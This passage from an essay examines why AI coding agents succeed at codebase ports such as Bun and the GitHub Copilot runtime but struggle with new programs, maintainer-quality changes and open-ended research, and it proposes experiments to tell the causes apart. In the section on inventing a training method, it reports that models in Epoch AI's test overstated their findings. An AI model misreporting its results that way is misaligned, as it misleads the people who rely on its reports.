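GitHub's port was slower and more gradual. The Copilot runtime is the harness behind GitHub's coding assistant and manages the agent's sessions, tools and model calls. Stephen Toub, an engineer at Microsoft, led its move from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust, and describes it in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). The work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests (proposed changes that someone reviews before merging), according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). The team replaced one component at a time in the live codebase and shipped 135 releases along the way (Engineer's Codex, *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026). Toub says the port used about $120,000 in tokens and three weeks of his own time, and estimates that a whole team would once have needed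 a year or two.

GitHub advertised the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of one engineer and a team of agents. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that Toub's colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages, and that no person read all 800,000 lines. The team relied instead on the runtime's existing end-to-end tests, which ran against the new code throughout, as Downie (2026) notes in *Making the migration affordable*.

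Downie also reports that Toub ported the part that coordinates sessions by having one agent session start 15 others, each with its own copy of the code and its own branch. This roughly matches the ability Irwin thought models lacked. The parent session can hand a smaller problem to a child session, which works on it in a separate context, and then come back to the result.

In a third, far cheaper project, one engineer rebuilt most of Next.js, a popular website framework, in about a week, according to sysdesign-wiki's *AI-assisted codebase rewrite*. The post announcing it listed four conditions for the success, starting with a well-specified target, and said the method would work much less well without any one of them.

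| Project | Size | Time | Cost in tokens | How the agents could tell what was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 535,000 lines of Zig | 11 days to merge | $165,000 | Old code and its tests |
| Copilot runtime | 800,000 lines of new Rust | 14.5 weeks | $120,000 | Old code and its end-to-end tests |
| vinext | 94% of the Next.js 16 interface | 1 week | $1,100 | A well-specified interface |

### Why ports suit an agent without experience

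Irwin's loop explains a good deal of this success. In a port, the agent doesn't need to form a mental model of the requirements, because the old program defines them. The tests reveal many of the differences between the new program and the old one. When a test fails, the code is what needs to change, since the test passed with the old program. That left the agents mostly with the steps that Irwin had said models were good at. Bun was especially well suited to this because its tests are in TypeScript and didn't need porting.

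A port also requires very little of a project's unwritten knowledge. If agents moved the payment service to Rust, they would copy the eleven-minute delay, and nobody would need to know why it is there. The reason matters only when someone wants to change the behaviour. Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* similarly argues that the code is a product's most faithful specification, because it is what users actually deal with.

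The context window wasn't a serious obstacle either, although Bun's old code would fill a million-token window five times at ten tokens a line, and the agents wrote 690 million tokens during the port. Each copy could find what it needed to know about the others' work in the porting guide, the memory table, the error lists and the code itself. This supports Mowshowitz's side of the argument about notes. Sumner had worked on Bun for five years, and three hours of conversation put a useful part of what he knew into a document that 64 copies could read. But he also stayed to watch, and he was the one who noticed the empty stand-ins.

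People's rewrites usually go wrong for a different reason. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a team typically estimates nine months, but the work takes 18 months or more because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one must copy. Bun's rewrite took eleven days, which left much less time for the old program to gain features.

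Sumner lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and says most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One Zig function, for example, silently ignored a leftover byte at the end of some text, while the Rust version crashed on it. Engineer's Codex says agents miss this kind of hidden behaviour. Avoiding such errors depends more on knowing both languages and reading carefully than on years of work on Bun.

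Another regression looks more like a failure of memory. An agent set the size of a storage block to 64 as a placeholder and left a comment saying that a later phase would fill in the real value. The old code had used at least 2,048. No later agent made the change, and Bun's limit on long file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too low for some real projects. As in the refund example, the information was written down, but nothing made anyone read it at the right time.

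So the ports rule out a ceiling for one large class of work, and by Sumner's and Toub's estimates the agents were faster than experienced teams. But the ports are weak evidence against the third premise, which concerns work that requires deciding how the software should behave.

### Building from a description

Engineer's Codex thinks new programs are harder for agents than rewrites, because often nobody can check whether the result is right. A benchmark can supply that check. NL2Repo, for example, gives an agent a plain-language description and has it build a complete repository from scratch. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) reports scores out of 100 of 75.3 for Claude Opus 5, 56.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 45.1 for GPT-5.5 and 33.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

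The agent can't have lost points for lack of experience with the project, since a project that doesn't exist yet has no history to learn. A context window that is too small is probably not the cause either. The same paper turns real Python projects into 10,159 practice tasks of the same kind, where the agent can't see the original program or its tests. The median program has 4,200 lines in 26 files, perhaps 42,000 tokens, which fits easily in a current context window.

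The larger tasks were harder all the same. The researchers measure the scope of a task as

scope = log₁₀(lines of code) + log₁₀(1 + number of direct dependencies) − 2

A program of 4,000 lines that relies directly on four outside packages has a scope of 3.6 + 0.7 − 2 = 2.3, and one ten times as long with the same number of packages has a scope of 3.3. Qwen3.8-Max, a strong Chinese model, succeeded fully in 23.0% of attempts at the fifth of tasks with the smallest scope and 13.4% of attempts at the fifth with the largest. A larger program has more parts that must work together, so its author has more chances to forget what one part needs from another.

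The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion weights on successful attempts at 5,577 of the tasks, and its NL2Repo score rose from 23.8 to 46.4, slightly above GPT-5.5's. The score was still rising at the largest amount of training they tried. None of the training was on the test projects, so the model had lacked general skill at building programs. That skill is a kind of experience, but one that a developer can put into the weights once, before release, for every customer. The gains on fixing bugs in existing projects were smaller, at 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.2 on its harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

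### Changes a maintainer would merge

Most coding benchmarks count a change as correct if the tests pass. By that standard, the leading models solve nearly all of SWE-bench Verified, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 96.0%. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, uses the stricter standard of whether the project's maintainer would merge the change. The best result in Anthropic's November comparison was 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

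The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the gap between 96% and 49% doesn't measure how much working code maintainers would reject. But the gap is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse when somebody judges the whole result, and with Goedecke's habit of rejecting most agent output at a glance.

This failure looks most like missing experience. A maintainer knows which helper function to reuse, which part of the code is about to disappear, and what the project has already tried. Lessons from a repository's past changes helped Li and colleagues' agent with some of this. But a maintainer may also reject a change for faults a good engineer would avoid on the first day, such as making it three times longer than necessary, fixing a symptom instead of the cause, or leaving out a test. Yang's calculator example involves this kind of judgement, though Yang thinks much of that judgement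 comes from knowing the surroundings.

Code that nobody would have merged can also pile up. SlopCodeBench (2026) measures how code quality changes as agents repeatedly extend a program, as happens in ordinary maintenance but not in a port. Suppose an agent stores each payroll rule as a special case, and by the tenth rule every addition breaks two others. If a skilled person who took over at that point would struggle just as much, the problem is the design, which the agent got wrong at the first or second rule, and not a failure to learn the program. Remembering the project better would not have prevented the mistake, but having seen other programs end up that way might have.

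Lockwood notes that Anthropic's C compiler and Cursor's FastRender web browser, two earlier showpieces for coding agents, had received no changes for months by July 2026. Their makers may simply have had no further use for them, but without ongoing changes, the projects can't show how well agents maintain a large program that agents wrote.

### Inventing a training method

AI research is software work in which nobody knows the right answer beforehand. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI reported asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models overstated their findings in their reports.

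A bigger budget might have helped, but the overstated reports suggest not by much. An agent that mistakes a weak result for a good one stops looking too early, and more money only delays that mistake. The problem seems to be poor judgement about evidence rather than not knowing the project.

Epoch AI also tried two newer models that already knew of the human method from training. They did better but did not fully solve the task, so the earlier models lacked more than knowledge of the method. Because the newer models were also stronger in general, their results don't show how much of the improvement came from knowing the method.

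*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reports similar results. Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, and the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the original authors had worked on their questions for a long time, so they may have wanted things that the agents had no way of knowing. An hour's conversation with them might have saved the work if that was the problem, but probably not if the agents had measured the wrong thing or drawn conclusions that their data didn't support.

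The third premise is most plausible for this kind of research. Researchers develop a sense of which ideas are worth trying, mostly from failed ideas that nobody published. Patel's and Lee's arguments about hunches apply better here than to ordinary programming, and Byrnes's doubts concern long efforts of this type. But the agents' poor judgment of evidence could also explain the test results so far.

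### Telling the causes apart

Each of these failures could come from missing experience, weak judgement or too small a budget. Experiments that change one thing at a time would help to separate these causes. The table shows roughly what each explanation predicts.

| Experiment | If experience is missing | If judgement is weak | If the budget is too small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the agent ten times the time and tokens | Little change | Little change | Large gain |
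| Give it the project's past reviews and failed attempts | Large gain | Small gain | Small gain |
| Give the same task to a skilled person new to the project | The person fails too | The person succeeds | The person succeeds, given enough time |
| Use a stronger model with the same material | Small gain | Large gain | Some gain, if it works faster |

The third experiment is probably the most useful and the least common. The 49.1% on FrontierCode is hard to interpret without knowing how often maintainers would merge a good engineer's first change to an unfamiliar project. If they merged half of these changes, the agents would be like ordinary newcomers, separated from maintainers by time on the project. If they merged nine-tenths, the agents would lack something that good engineers bring to a new project.

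The causes are also hard to separate. An agent with a larger budget can read more of the project's history, so a gain from extra tokens may be a gain from experience. A stronger model may make better use of the same notes. If past reviews don't help, the agent may have picked the wrong ones, as Sonnet 4.5 did with its own summaries. To blame the fixed weights, a researcher would have to show that the agent failed with the right material in its context, and that the same model succeeded after training on that material. Gou and colleagues' experiment with failed repairs comes closest to this, but the records helped more when they were in the context than when the model was trained on them.

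FrontierCode's standard would suit a test of this kind. An agent could work through one project's tasks in date order and see after each one whether the maintainer would have merged its change, and why. A second copy of the agent would do the same tasks without seeing the verdicts. If the first copy pulled ahead and a skilled newcomer improved at a similar rate, the agent would have lacked experience, which notes could supply. If the newcomer improved and the agent did not, despite seeing every verdict, that would support Patel's complaint.
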